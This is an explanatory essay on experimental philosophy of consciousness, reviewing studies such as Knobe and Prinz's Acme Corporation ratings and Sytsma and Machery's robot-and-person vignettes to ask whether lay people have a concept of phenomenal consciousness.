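# Testing whether people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness: experiments with functionally equivalent entities

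## What the experiment is meant to find out

Experimental philosophers of consciousness study what people think feelings such as pain are, and which beings they think have them. One method is to ask people about two beings that behave alike. Suppose a person and a robot each touch a hot plate. Both immediately pull back, say "ouch", and avoid the plate afterwards. Researchers give this story to readers with no training in philosophy and ask whether the person felt pain and whether the robot did.

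Researchers call the story a vignette and the question after it a probe. A reader who judges that the robot felt pain has made an ascription of pain to the robot. If the same reader grants pain to the person and refuses it to the robot, then something other than behaviour is guiding the answers. It could be the thought that only one of the two can feel. It could also be a guess about the robot's wiring, or a belief that pain needs flesh. To get at the first possibility, experimenters try to build a matched pair. They describe two beings as functionally equivalent, which means alike in inputs, in behaviour and in what their inner states do, yet such that only one should seem able to feel to someone who has the idea of feeling in the first place. (Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, two philosophers who work on these experiments, have set two requirements for such a pair.)

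The functional role of pain is its pattern of typical causes and effects. In a deliberately crude example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. There is also something it is like to feel the pain of a burnt hand, and philosophers call this felt side of mental life phenomenal consciousness.

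Nobody has a good definition of phenomenal consciousness. Ned Block, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, concedes that one can only point to it, and gives as examples what happens when people see, hear, smell, taste and have pains. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, adds cases that fall outside it. People do not feel their fingernails grow, and someone can intend all morning to stop for lunch at 11:45 without feeling anything of that intention. As Schwitzgebel says, such examples work only if the audience already has one obvious concept that fits the positive cases and excludes the negative ones. They can therefore explain what philosophers are talking about, but they are no evidence that other people have the concept, which is what the experiment has to test.

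In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers sorts mental notions by asking whether something could be a case of one without any particular feel. Learning passes this test, because a system that adapts to its surroundings in the right way has learned, whatever it feels. Sensation, in its central sense, does not. Pain is harder to classify because Chalmers thinks the everyday notion mixes the feeling and the functional role in some proportion that nobody has worked out. This makes the hot plate case hard to interpret. A reader might have a perfectly good idea of felt pain and still say that the robot was in pain because it did what things in pain do.

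In these experiments, a phenomenal concept is one whose correct use depends on whether something is felt, and not only on what the thing does. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, and Balog (2009), in *Phenomenal Concepts*, use the same term for the special concepts that people apply to their own experience, and which many suppose they gain by having it. They use it in the debate on the explanatory gap, which is the apparent gap between any physical account of the brain and what its owner feels. The experiments do not need to settle the separate dispute about how those concepts work.

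### Three questions about the robot

The experiment is meant to find out whether people have a concept of feeling that is distinct from any concept of function. This is a different question from whether the robot feels pain, and from whether people believe it does, which could be found out with a poll.

These questions are easy to confuse, partly because people with very different concepts can give the same answer. Chalmers strongly insists on the difference between feeling and function, yet he argues that any system with the right functional organisation will have the same sort of experience, whatever its material. He would presumably say that a robot with the same functional organisation as a person felt pain. Someone else might agree, but only because they take "feels pain" to mean pulling back, crying out and staying away from hot plates. Both ascribe pain to the robot, but only Chalmers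 uses a phenomenal concept to do so. Denying that the robot feels pain doesn't show that someone has a phenomenal concept either, since they might deny it because the robot has no nerves, and mean by "pain" a condition of damaged tissue.

Surveys of which beings people credit with feelings therefore do not settle whether people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Reuter, reviewing this research in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reports that people attribute a wide range of such states to babies, adults and mammals, but mostly deny them to corporations, the dead and (with some complications) robots. These results leave open what people were asking themselves when they made those judgments.

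Having feelings is also different from having a concept of them. A newborn with colic is surely in pain but presumably has no concept of pain. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, makes the same point about adults, arguing that researchers need evidence that people have the concept and that their being conscious is not such evidence. Wyrwa also distinguishes a single general concept, covering everything felt from toothache to the look of a sunset, from more specific ones. People might have a concept of felt pain and another of felt colour without having a general concept that covers both. The hot plate case concerns only pain, so an experimenter would need to test many other states as well to show that people have the general concept.

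### What depends on the answer

Much of the philosophy of consciousness assumes that everyone already has the concept. Chalmers writes that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world. Wyrwa has collected similar statements from other authors, including Philip Goff's remark that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock. The shared assumption, which Wyrwa calls the obviousness claim, is that ordinary people notice, even if they have no words for it, that their conscious states have a felt character. This is an empirical claim about people's minds, but for a long time philosophers made it without collecting any data.

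The so-called hard problem of consciousness draws support from the claim that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) first describes what he calls the easy problems, such as how a brain tells stimuli apart, integrates information or reports on its own states. They may take a century or two to solve, but it is clear what a solution would look like, because each concerns a function, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers uses a comparison with genetics to show that this is a different sort of problem. Someone who accepts that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", since to be a gene is to do that job. Chalmers says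 it is no such mistake to accept a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports, and still complain that nobody has explained how any of it is experienced.

The experiment can bear on this step because the step is about concepts. If the ordinary concept of experience were a concept of a function, anyone who used that concept to make the complaint about experience would be as confused as someone who made the complaint about the gene. Philosophers could still raise the hard problem with a concept of their own, but they would have to explain where they got it and why it is a good one. They could no longer say that everybody has always known about what it describes.

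The book contains a little evidence for Chalmers's side. He reports that in informal surveys of academics and students in various fields, people say there is something further to explain by two or three to one. This result is hard to interpret, because he doesn't say how he put the question, and an audience that has just heard the hard problem explained may have picked up the concept from the explanation.

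On the other side stand the analytic functionalists. Functionalism in general is the view that what makes a state a pain is its role and not what it is made of. Analytic functionalism adds a thesis about meaning: ordinary mental words are defined by causal roles, and the definitions lie in platitudes that every competent speaker knows. David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical* *Identifications* (1972), treats common-sense psychology as a folk theory and holds that a mental state, "say, an experience", is definable as whatever occupies a certain causal role. (He is a slightly reluctant member of the school. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, says he does not know whether he is a "functionalist", given how people quarrel over the term.)

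Lewis also supplied the method for writing such definitions down. Take the platitudes about pain, join them into one long sentence, and put a variable in place of every mental word. With C(a, b) for "a tends to cause b", the crude theory of pain becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w [ C(injury, x) ∧ C(x, y) ∧ C(x, z) ∧ C(x, w) ∧ C(x, wincing or moaning) ]

In words, the sentence says that there are four states such that injury tends to cause the first, which tends to cause the other three and also wincing or moaning. Here x replaces "pain", y the belief that something is wrong with the body, z the desire to be rid of the state, and w anxiety. (A fuller theory would give y, z and w causes and effects of their own.) The sentence contains no mental words, so it can define them without circularity. A being is in pain when it is in the state that has the causes and effects given for x. If the robot at the hot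 plate has inner states that fit the completed sentence, it is in pain, and a speaker who denies this has either missed something about the robot or misused the word "pain".

Both camps accept that people feel pain. Lewis insists at the end of *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that a theory of what pain is has to be a theory of how pain feels. The camps disagree over whether "feels" expresses anything beyond a causal role. Chalmers answers that someone who wonders whether another person is having a colour experience is not wondering whether that person is processing light in a certain way. This may well be true of Chalmers himself, but whether it is true of people in general can be tested.

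Such a test could count directly against only the analytic version of functionalism. Psychofunctionalists take the causal roles from scientific psychology and make no claim about what speakers mean. Many materialists grant that the concept of pain differs from any physical or functional concept, but hold that both pick out the same state, as "heat" and "molecular motion" do. Even analytic functionalists could question a negative result, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the platitudes need not be ones that a speaker can produce on the spot, and it may take patient questioning to bring them out. A participant's quick "no" to the robot after briefly reading the vignette would therefore not refute them.

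### The nation of China and the zombie

Long before anyone ran an experiment, philosophers devised pairs of this kind and judged the cases themselves. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an extract from the essay "Troubles with Functionalism", starts with a body that looks like yours on the outside. A crowd of little men sit in its hollow head, in front of a bank of lights and a set of buttons. They carry out a machine table, a list of rules that specify, for each state and input, what to do and which state to go into next. Each man has one rule, and a card on the wall shows the current state. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the table describes you, the body will do what you would do.

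Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion at the time, each with a two-way radio. Satellites display the state card, and the people control the artificial body for an hour. By the functionalist's criterion, this system is functionally equivalent to you. But Block sees a "prima facie doubt" whether there is anything it is like to be this system.

A zombie, as Chalmers defines it, is physically identical to a conscious being but is not conscious. Robert Kirk discussed such creatures in the 1970s, and Chalmers later made them famous. A zombie matches its conscious counterpart more closely than Block's nation of China does, because it duplicates the person's brain as well as their functional organisation. Block leaves the reader to judge whether the nation of China feels anything, but a zombie lacks feeling by definition, so the only question is whether the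 description makes sense. If it does, the concept of feeling is not the concept of any physical or functional property.

Many philosophers react as Block and Chalmers hoped. Even Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, accept that many people have a strong intuition that the Chinese system lacks mental states like ours, and that almost any kind of functionalism is false if the intuition is right. But the reaction has several possible sources. The system is enormous and slow, and it is made up of people who already have minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett attributed such intuitions to prejudice against creatures with strange shapes and long reaction times, and William Lycan attributed them to prejudice against things with widely scattered parts. Another suggestion is that nobody can keep all the relevant functional detail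 in mind at once, so anyone who rejects the system has pictured something simpler than a working mind. For that reason alone, a reader with a purely functional concept of pain could deny that the system feels pain.

Block saw some of this when he warned that appeals to intuition about what has a mind are "especially suspicious", since a lump of quivering grey matter seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. He answered that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings. That may help us decide which systems feel, but it doesn't show which concept another person's reaction is based on.

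In any case, one philosopher is a small and unusual sample. Years of reading about qualia (felt qualities) may sharpen a concept that everyone has or create a new one, and the philosopher can't tell which by introspection. Lewis and Chalmers both had this training and gave opposite accounts of what "experience" means. Chalmers says that argument across this divide often ends in table pounding. There is also some direct evidence that philosophers differ from other people. In an experiment by Sytsma and Machery that Reuter describes, lay participants were more likely than people with a philosophical background to say that a simple robot saw red. The word "zombie" is another problem, because experiments suggest that its familiar sense affects how people read the philosophers' descriptions.

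Philosophers have also been wrong about common sense when they felt most certain of it. Several thought the everyday idea of pain rules out unfelt pain, and one of them gave the example of a soldier, wounded in battle, who notices nothing until the fighting is over. Reuter and Sytsma presented that case to ordinary readers. About 70 per cent chose the statement that the soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, over the statement that he has no pain, which the philosophers had expected nearly everyone to choose. Later studies suggest that answers about pain shift a good deal with context, so this result does not settle what people mean by the word.

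## Why the two entities must match in function and behaviour

Experimental work on this question began in 2008, when the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published studies of which things, including companies, people credit with feelings. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* traces the whole experimental philosophy of mind back to their article. A company is a natural test case because it resembles a person in some of the respects that functionalists care about but has no nerves or flesh of its own. It has plans, takes in information and acts on it. If people readily say that a company wants things but hesitate to say that it feels things, that may be because they have a concept of feeling and think it doesn't apply to companies.

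Knobe and Prinz asked people about particular states rather than whether a company is phenomenally conscious because, as Reuter points out, everyday English has no word for phenomenal consciousness, and "conscious" usually means awake. They wrote ten sentences about an invented firm, the Acme Corporation. Five ascribed states that philosophers usually take to be felt: joy, depression, pain, a sudden urge and the vivid imagining of a purple square. The other five ascribed states such as beliefs and intentions. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural").

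The sentences about beliefs and intentions had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, and the sentences about feelings between 2.1 and 4.7. In his Scientific American article *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe reports that participants balked at every sentence that gave Acme a feeling. This slightly overstates the result, because 4.7 is on the natural side of the midpoint. Knobe and Prinz were surprised by the high rating for the sentence in which Acme was "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising". In a quick follow-up, it averaged 2.9, or 3.9 with "feeling" in place of "experiencing", and they attributed the first score to chance.

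There is little doubt that people talk about companies as having beliefs and intentions more readily than feelings, but the reason is disputed. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, gave the same ten sentences to 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh. The average ratings were 5.6 to 6.5 for beliefs and intentions and 1.6 to 4.0 for feelings. The sudden urge again scored highest among the feelings, at 4.0, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its lead. It is also the only one of the five feeling sentences that ties the feeling to something companies ordinarily do. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015) reports four later experiments in which participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Participants also got angry at companies that behaved as villains but had no matching sympathy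 for companies that were victims.

Knobe and Prinz considered two explanations. People might connect the phrase "feeling upset" with a single concept, that of being upset, and judge that no company could meet its conditions. Or they might take the phrase to require both that Acme is upset and that it really feels something, and judge that Acme can be upset but cannot feel anything. If the second explanation is right, people should accept the sentence once the word "feeling" is removed. Knobe and Prinz tested this with two pairs of sentences. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, and "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9.

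They concluded that people with no training in philosophy do have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that the word "feeling" expresses it. People refuse to apply it to companies, they thought, because of what companies are physically, and a company's functional organisation is no obstacle. This is a version of what researchers call the embodiment hypothesis, the claim that people ascribe feelings partly by bodily make-up, apart from function. (The right make-up need not look human, since participants in another of their studies allowed that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad.)

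### The two requirements

Sytsma and Machery objected that a company differs from a person in much more than what it is made of. For example, it can't smile, laugh or wag a tail. Readers who think of joy as a state that causes such behaviour will find it weird to say that Acme is experiencing great joy, whether or not they have any concept of joy as something felt. Someone who understood joy only through a list of causes and effects, as in Lewis's definitions, could give exactly the answers that Knobe and Prinz collected.

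To show that lay people have the concept, Sytsma and Machery argue, experimenters have to establish two things:

1. Lay people ascribe states that philosophers usually take to be felt to some agents and refuse them to others.
2. In drawing this line, lay people are not simply responding to functional or behavioural differences between the agents.

The second requirement, that the two entities match in function and behaviour, concerns what an experimenter can learn from people's answers. It does not define what a phenomenal concept is. Sytsma and Machery explicitly allow that people might have the concept and still rely on behavioural or functional cues when they apply it. We all do this to some extent, because we have little else to go on when we judge what other people feel.

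People can tell that a cup of coffee is hot from its steam, yet their concept of heat differs from their concept of steam. An experimenter who only watched them call steaming cups hot and other cups cold could not discover this, because someone who used "hot" to mean just "steaming" would sort the cups the same way. The experimenter would need two cups that seemed to steam alike, one hot and the other filled with cold water and dry ice. A pair of entities matched in function and behaviour is meant to separate the concept of feeling from the concept of behaviour in the same way.

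The distinction between a cue and a meaning is also a problem for functionalists. In a blog post, *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, the philosopher Mark Phelan uses various experiments to argue that ordinary people conceive of mental states, including felt ones, as functional relations. The commenter Eric Thomson replied that people might well use causal roles to decide who is in which state without thinking that the state consists in its causal role. Thomson's example is a grandmother with a stomach ache, who presumably thinks her stomach hurts because of how it feels to her.

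People who have the concept can still say the same about two entities that behave alike, as with the person and the robot at the hot plate, so even a test with a perfectly matched pair can fail to show that they have it. Treating a matched pair differently is therefore good evidence that participants have the concept, but treating the pair alike is somewhat weaker evidence that they lack it.

### Burritos and lawsuits

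In their first study, Sytsma and Machery tested whether people think Acme behaves differently from a person. Knobe and Prinz's conclusion depended on any such difference being unimportant. Besides the 51 people who rated the original sentences, 22 rated ten sentences about things Acme did. Five described ordinary corporate acts, such as suing a competitor, building a factory or hiring a head of marketing, and averaged between 6.2 and 6.7. The other five described things that only an individual can do or undergo: eating a burrito with hot sauce, walking the dog, napping on the sleeper-sofa, having insomnia and dying in a mugging. These averaged between 1.2 and 2.0.

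This gap is larger than the one for mental states, though Sytsma and Machery describe the two as comparable. Averaged over the sentences, their participants rated corporate acts 4.9 points above individual ones, and beliefs and intentions 3.6 points above feelings. Everybody knows that companies can't eat, which explains the burrito result without supposing that people have a special concept of burrito-eating reserved for beings with bodies of a certain material. The result for joy and pain could have an equally ordinary explanation.

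This study doesn't show that the behavioural explanation is correct. People might find "Acme is eating a burrito" weird because they think companies can't eat, and "Acme is feeling excruciating pain" weird because they think companies can't feel pain. To show that beliefs about a company's behaviour produce judgements about its feelings, a researcher would have to change those beliefs and see whether the judgements change too. But anyone who wants to use the Acme data as evidence that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness has to rule out the behavioural explanation.

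Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, found the behavioural explanation somewhat mysterious, because Knobe and Prinz had compared two sorts of sentence about the same company, and it was unclear how a difference between companies and people could explain a difference between those sentences. It could do so if people associate joy and pain with behaviours companies can't perform, such as smiling and wincing, but associate intentions with behaviours companies perform all the time, such as carrying out plans. The explanation therefore depends on which behaviours people associate with which states, and Sytsma and Machery had not measured that.

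Arico's complaint about a missing comparison is stronger. None of these studies asked people to rate the same sentences about a person. It is odd to say that anyone is now vividly imagining a purple square, and if the sentence sounds almost as odd about Sasha as about Acme, we learn little about companies from its low score for Acme. Arico therefore argues that an experiment on feelings in groups needs two controls: sentences about states that are not felt, and sentences about individuals. The experiment can then test whether the gap in ratings between feelings and other states is larger for groups than for individuals, which statisticians call an interaction.

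### The word "feeling" and the court's ruling

Knobe and Prinz's comparison of "upset" with "feeling upset" is harder to dismiss than their ten sentences. Acme is equally unable to smile in both sentences, so at first sight this can't be why people accept one and reject the other. Sytsma and Machery accept this, but object that the sentences differ in another way. In one sentence Acme was upset about the court's recent ruling, while in the other it was just feeling upset. Similarly, it regretted its recent decision in one sentence and was just feeling regret in another. Only the sentences without "feeling" included what Acme was upset about or regretted, which could have made them sound more natural.

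In a second study with the same 51 participants, the extra words were moved to the other sentence in each pair.

| Sentence | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, without "feeling" | 6.1 (with extra words) | 3.2 (no extra words) |
| Regret, with "feeling" | 2.8 (no extra words) | 3.9 (with extra words) |
| Upset, without "feeling" | 5.3 (with extra words) | 3.0 (no extra words) |
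| Upset, with "feeling" | 1.9 (no extra words) | 3.9 (with extra words) |

The order reversed and people now preferred the sentences with "feeling", but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .15 for regret and .059 for upset). Sytsma and Machery took this to support their view that the extra words had produced Knobe and Prinz's result.

However, Sytsma and Machery's own sentences have the same defect in reverse. They moved the object to the sentence that had lacked it, instead of giving it to both sentences or neither. "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence, so it was likely to get low ratings. Together, the two experiments are consistent with both explanations. Suppose that the extra words add a fixed number of points to a rating and that the word "feeling" takes away a fixed number. For "upset", the two effects work together in Knobe and Prinz's experiment and produce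 a difference of 3.4 points. In Sytsma and Machery's, they work against each other and leave a difference of 0.9. The extra words would then add about 2.15 points, and "feeling" would take away about 1.25. The same calculation for "regret" gives 2.0 and 1.3. These figures are only rough, because the participants were different people and the effects may not simply add up, but they show why the reversed result doesn't refute Knobe and Prinz's idea.

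Addressing the dispute required an experiment with all the combinations, and Arico ran one. Arico wrote eight versions of each of twelve basic sentences, varying whether the subject was a group or an individual, whether the sentence contained a word like "feeling", and whether it supplied a context. For example, readers might see "McDonalds is upset" or "McDonalds is feeling upset", with or without "about the court's recent ruling" at the end. Four corresponding sentences were about somebody called Donald.

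People rated the sentences about groups as much more natural when they had a context (t(28) = 4.92, where t is the difference divided by its standard error), both with the word "feeling" and without it. For individuals, context made no detectable difference (t(31) = −0.14, p = .89). The interaction between context and type of subject was very clear (p = .00002). The word "feeling" made no reliable difference. This is evidence against Knobe and Prinz's claim that people accept that a company is upset and deny only that it feels upset. It also suggests that the 1.25 points in the rough calculation above came from something other than that word, perhaps from differences between the two samples.

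It is less clear what Arico's result shows about the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The sentences meant to ascribe unfelt states include "The battalion is in excruciating pain" and "Jamba Juice had great joy". Most philosophers would say that these ascribe feelings just as much as the versions with "feeling" do. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel raised this objection with Arico, who thinks it can be answered. Arico followed the earlier experiments in treating the word "feeling" as the mark of a felt state, but expressed doubt about that assumption. If "in pain" and "feeling pain" mean the same to participants, they should rate the two versions equally whether or not they have the concept.

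### Can a company be depressed?

Knobe and Prinz had anticipated the objection that companies and people differ in function. They asked readers to suppose that Microsoft has a department that monitors cash flow. When cash runs low, it warns all the other departments, which pause their projects and consider where they may have gone wrong. Knobe and Prinz argued that this state has much the same causes and effects as a person's depression. If so, a company can have a state that fills the functional role of depression, and people who deny that Acme is depressed must have some other reason.

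The defence describes a company that could exist, but the participants read about Acme, and nobody told them that it had a department of this kind. The experiment works only if people believe that Acme has the functional role, and it seems unlikely that many of them imagined the cash-flow monitor while rating a one-line sentence.

Sytsma and Machery think a different problem is more important. A functional role can be more or less abstract. With C(a, b) again for "a tends to cause b", an abstract role for depression might be

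C(bad results, x) ∧ C(x, less activity) ∧ C(x, reflection on past mistakes)

The Microsoft of the example has a state that fits this. But a more concrete role for the same state would go on

... ∧ C(x, insomnia) ∧ C(x, changed appetite) ∧ C(x, persistent headaches)

and no company has a state that fits that. Sytsma and Machery took symptoms of this kind from the first website that came up in a search for "recognizing depression". They ignored the psychiatrists' manual on purpose, since they wanted to know how ordinary people think of the condition. Their own participants had rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" at 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9.

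Two entities can therefore be functionally equivalent at one level of detail and quite different at another. An experimenter may write a vignette with the abstract role in mind, but the entities need to match in the role that participants use when they answer. If participants use the concrete role, Acme and a depressed person are badly matched, even if the diagram of Acme's departments and warnings corresponds neatly to a human mind.

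Knobe and Prinz's original defence already contains a good reply. They say the company's state resembles human depression at least as closely as a company's intentions resemble human intentions, and people readily attribute intentions to companies. If a loose, abstract resemblance is enough for an intention, it is unclear why depression should need headaches. One possible answer is that the ordinary idea of an intention includes few bodily details. A person or a company that intends to release a product in January makes preparations and then releases it. So people could be using a concrete role for every state and still produce the pattern Knobe and Prinz found, because companies can fill the concrete role for some states. Sytsma and Machery say only that it is at best an open question which sort of role people use.

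Their third study tested this for depression. In it, 48 students read about John, a stockbroker who tells investors that depression is a drop in activity after a bad turn of events, which gives time to reflect and change plans. John then describes Acme in the words that Knobe and Prinz had used for Microsoft. His speech ended with "Acme Corporation is depressed" for half of the students and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" for the other half, so this time the two statements differed only in the word "feeling".

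If Knobe and Prinz were right, the description should have made the first statement sound natural and left the second sounding weird. The averages were 4.1 and 4.0, nearly identical and almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. With this many participants, there was roughly a three in four chance of detecting a large difference. Sytsma and Machery infer that "feeling" does not necessarily signal a felt state. They also suspect that the abstract role did not sway participants, who took John to be using "depressed" in a technical sense that some accepted more readily than others.

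However, the abstract role does seem to have had some effect. People rated "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" 1.9 without any story, but a very similar sentence got 4.1 with the story. The comparison is loose, because the students were different and a stockbroker's speech would bring to mind the established use of "depressed" for markets and prices. Still, the rise of two points is about as large as the effect of the extra words in the sentences about the court's ruling. If the description of Acme's function caused the rise, people's willingness to ascribe depression depends a good deal on what they think the company does, which is the possibility Knobe and Prinz needed to exclude.

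### Whose feelings are they?

Another difficulty is that a sentence that names a group may describe only its members. When someone says that the team is exhausted, they usually mean that the players are. Linguists call this a distributive reading. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally read sentences about the mental states of groups this way.

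If they are right, the Acme experiment did not test how participants think about a company's mind. Knobe and Prinz's interpretation works only if participants were thinking of the company as something over and above its staff. If participants were thinking of the staff instead, they could accept that employees feel joy and pain and still find it strange to say that a whole workforce is in excruciating pain or is imagining a purple square. It is normal, however, to say that the people in charge all expect profits to rise. The ratings could therefore differ without any participant denying that something can have feelings, and the data would not meet even the first of Sytsma and Machery's requirements.

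A distributive reading might also explain Arico's finding about context. Adding "after they won the Super Bowl" to "The Giants felt proud" explains why a whole football team would be in the same state. A sentence about an individual needs no such explanation, since one person's pride does not have to coincide with anyone else's. Arico mentions another possibility, that people use "felt proud" more loosely when talking about winning championships. The twelve groups in that experiment included a sorority, a battalion and a board of trustees, and it is especially easy to read sentences about such groups as being about their members. People may be less inclined to read a sentence about a faceless corporation that way.

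However, there is some evidence that people can think of a group as having a mind of its own, at least when a researcher asks them about it. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its individual members. If talk about a group's mind were only shorthand for talk about its members' minds, people should attribute more mind to the members when they attribute more to the group. But people may not think of Acme as having its own mind when they read that Acme is feeling upset, so a researcher who uses groups would have to check this for every sentence.

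### How much a mismatched pair can tell

The case for matching is at bottom about probability. A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone has no idea whether lay people have a phenomenal concept and starts with a probability of 0.5. Bayes's rule gives the probability they should have after seeing a result:

P(concept | result) = P(result | concept) × 0.5 / [P(result | concept) × 0.5 + P(result | no concept) × 0.5]

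Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that lay people have the concept is 0.5 before the experiment. If they have it, the probability that they will refuse to attribute joy and pain to a company is 0.90. If they lack it, the probability is still 0.85, because companies cannot smile or wince. When the experimenter finds that people do refuse, the probability that they have the concept becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or about 0.51. The result Knobe and Prinz hoped for is therefore almost no evidence that people have the concept.

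With a matched pair, the result is less certain in advance. Some people who have the concept will treat the two entities alike, for the reasons given earlier, so the chance of seeing a difference in treatment if lay people have the concept may be only 0.70. If they lack the concept, they have little reason to treat the entities differently, and the chance might be 0.10. Seeing a difference then raises the probability that lay people have the concept from 0.5 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875. The table also covers the case where people treat the entities alike.

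| Comparison and result | Chance of result with the concept | Chance without it | Probability of the concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and person, difference | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Company and person, no difference | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Matched pair, difference | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| Matched pair, no difference | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Repeating the company experiment would not help much. On these numbers, it would take about 34 independent successes to reach the probability of 0.875 that a single success with the matched pair provides. Even that estimate is too low, because the repetitions would not really be independent. If people lack the concept, whatever made them deny that Acme feels joy in the first experiment would make them deny it in all the others. A large and reliable effect could therefore be repeated for years without making it much clearer whether people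 have the concept.

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the 0.10 chance of a difference among people who lack the concept. Sytsma and Machery proposed to lower this chance by comparing two individuals, a simple robot and a person, and describing their behaviour in the same words. They admitted that their own objection to Knobe and Prinz might still apply, because readers can assume that the person can do things the robot cannot, even when both do the same thing in the vignette. If such assumptions raised the chance of a difference without the concept from 0.10 to 0.50, finding a difference would raise the probability that people have the concept to only 0.58, rather than 0.875.

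## Choosing the second entity: neither too different nor too similar

If a company is too different from a person to make a useful comparison, an obvious remedy is to choose something much more similar, such as Data, the android who serves as a starship officer in Star Trek: The Next Generation. Data has a face, a body and a job, and can hold a conversation, so participants could hardly cite an inability to laugh as a reason to deny that he feels joy.

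Sytsma and Machery think that Data is too similar to a human being for this purpose. People are unlikely to answer very differently about the two, and similar answers wouldn't show whether participants lack a concept of feeling apart from function or have one and think that Data feels things. Using a company has a different problem, because a difference in the answers could have too many causes to prove much.

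We can extend the invented numbers from the company example to this case. Suppose the chance that participants distinguish Data from a person is 0.15 if they have the concept and 0.05 if they lack it. If they treat the two alike, the probability that they have the concept falls only from 0.5 to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95), or about 0.47. If they distinguish the two, it rises to 0.75, but the chance of that result is only one in ten.

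When participants judge two entities alike, they may lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness, or the experimenters may have chosen a pair that even people with the concept would judge alike. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters need some evidence, besides the lay participants' own answers, that people who have the concept would tell the two entities apart. Similarly, a doctor who gets a negative result from a blood test wants to know that the test comes out positive in patients who certainly have the disease.

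Similarity to a person is not quite a single scale, as the enchanted chair in Knobe and Prinz's studies shows. A sorceress has given this chair a mind, and it thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly. Asked whether it could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the company Acme. Yet a chair is physically about as different from a person as a company is. Sytsma and Machery suggest that people assume a magic chair can do whatever happy and sad creatures do, but don't assume this about a company. The experiment needs an entity that functions much like a person but is very different in whatever makes people doubt that it feels, and nobody knows in advance what that is.

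They chose a fairly simple robot that does not look human. It is an individual, it can do a task that would indicate a particular feeling in a person, and it seemed different enough from a person that someone with the concept of phenomenal consciousness would probably deny that it had the feeling.

### Jimmy and Timmy

The robot, Jimmy, is modeled on Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. The picture shown to participants looks like a slimmer Shakey. In a later version of the vignette, which Sytsma prints in full, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. The person, Timmy, is a normal undergraduate.

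Sytsma and Machery (2010), in *Two conceptions of subjective experience*, gave each participant one of four stories. In two of them, Jimmy or Timmy completes the task of picking out a red box from boxes of different colours and putting it in front of a door, and the question was whether he or it saw red. In the other two, the red box gives Jimmy or Timmy an electric shock, he or it does not try to move the box again, and the question was whether he or it felt pain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

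The survey ran online, and 671 people completed it. The researchers excluded 68, some because they had left out biographical details and others because their comments suggested a misunderstanding, for example that the robot was under remote control or that "see red" meant "is angry". That left 372 philosophers and 231 lay participants. The study defined "philosopher" broadly, as anyone with some graduate training in philosophy or a completed or current undergraduate major in it. Counting only those with graduate training did not change the results.

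| Average rating (standard deviation) | Lay participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Timmy saw red | 5.98 (1.25) | 5.90 (1.46) |
| Jimmy saw red | 5.15 (1.85) | 3.48 (1.94) |
| Timmy felt pain | 6.15 (1.01) | 6.44 (0.87) |
| Jimmy felt pain | 2.54 (1.99) | 2.02 (1.53) |

All eight averages differ significantly from the midpoint. (Two printed figures need correcting or explaining. The four lay groups add up to 228 people and not 231. The article also gives the gap between Jimmy's seeing red and feeling pain, among lay participants, as 0.87 standard deviations, but its own averages imply about 1.36.)

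Sytsma and Machery reasoned that seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of felt states, so someone with a general concept of phenomenal consciousness should notice what they have in common and deny both to a robot that feels nothing. On average, philosophers did deny both, while lay participants denied only the pain. The researchers concluded that lay people do not think about experience the way philosophers do. Wyrwa reports that a large replication project in experimental philosophy reproduced the central result, again finding lay people more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

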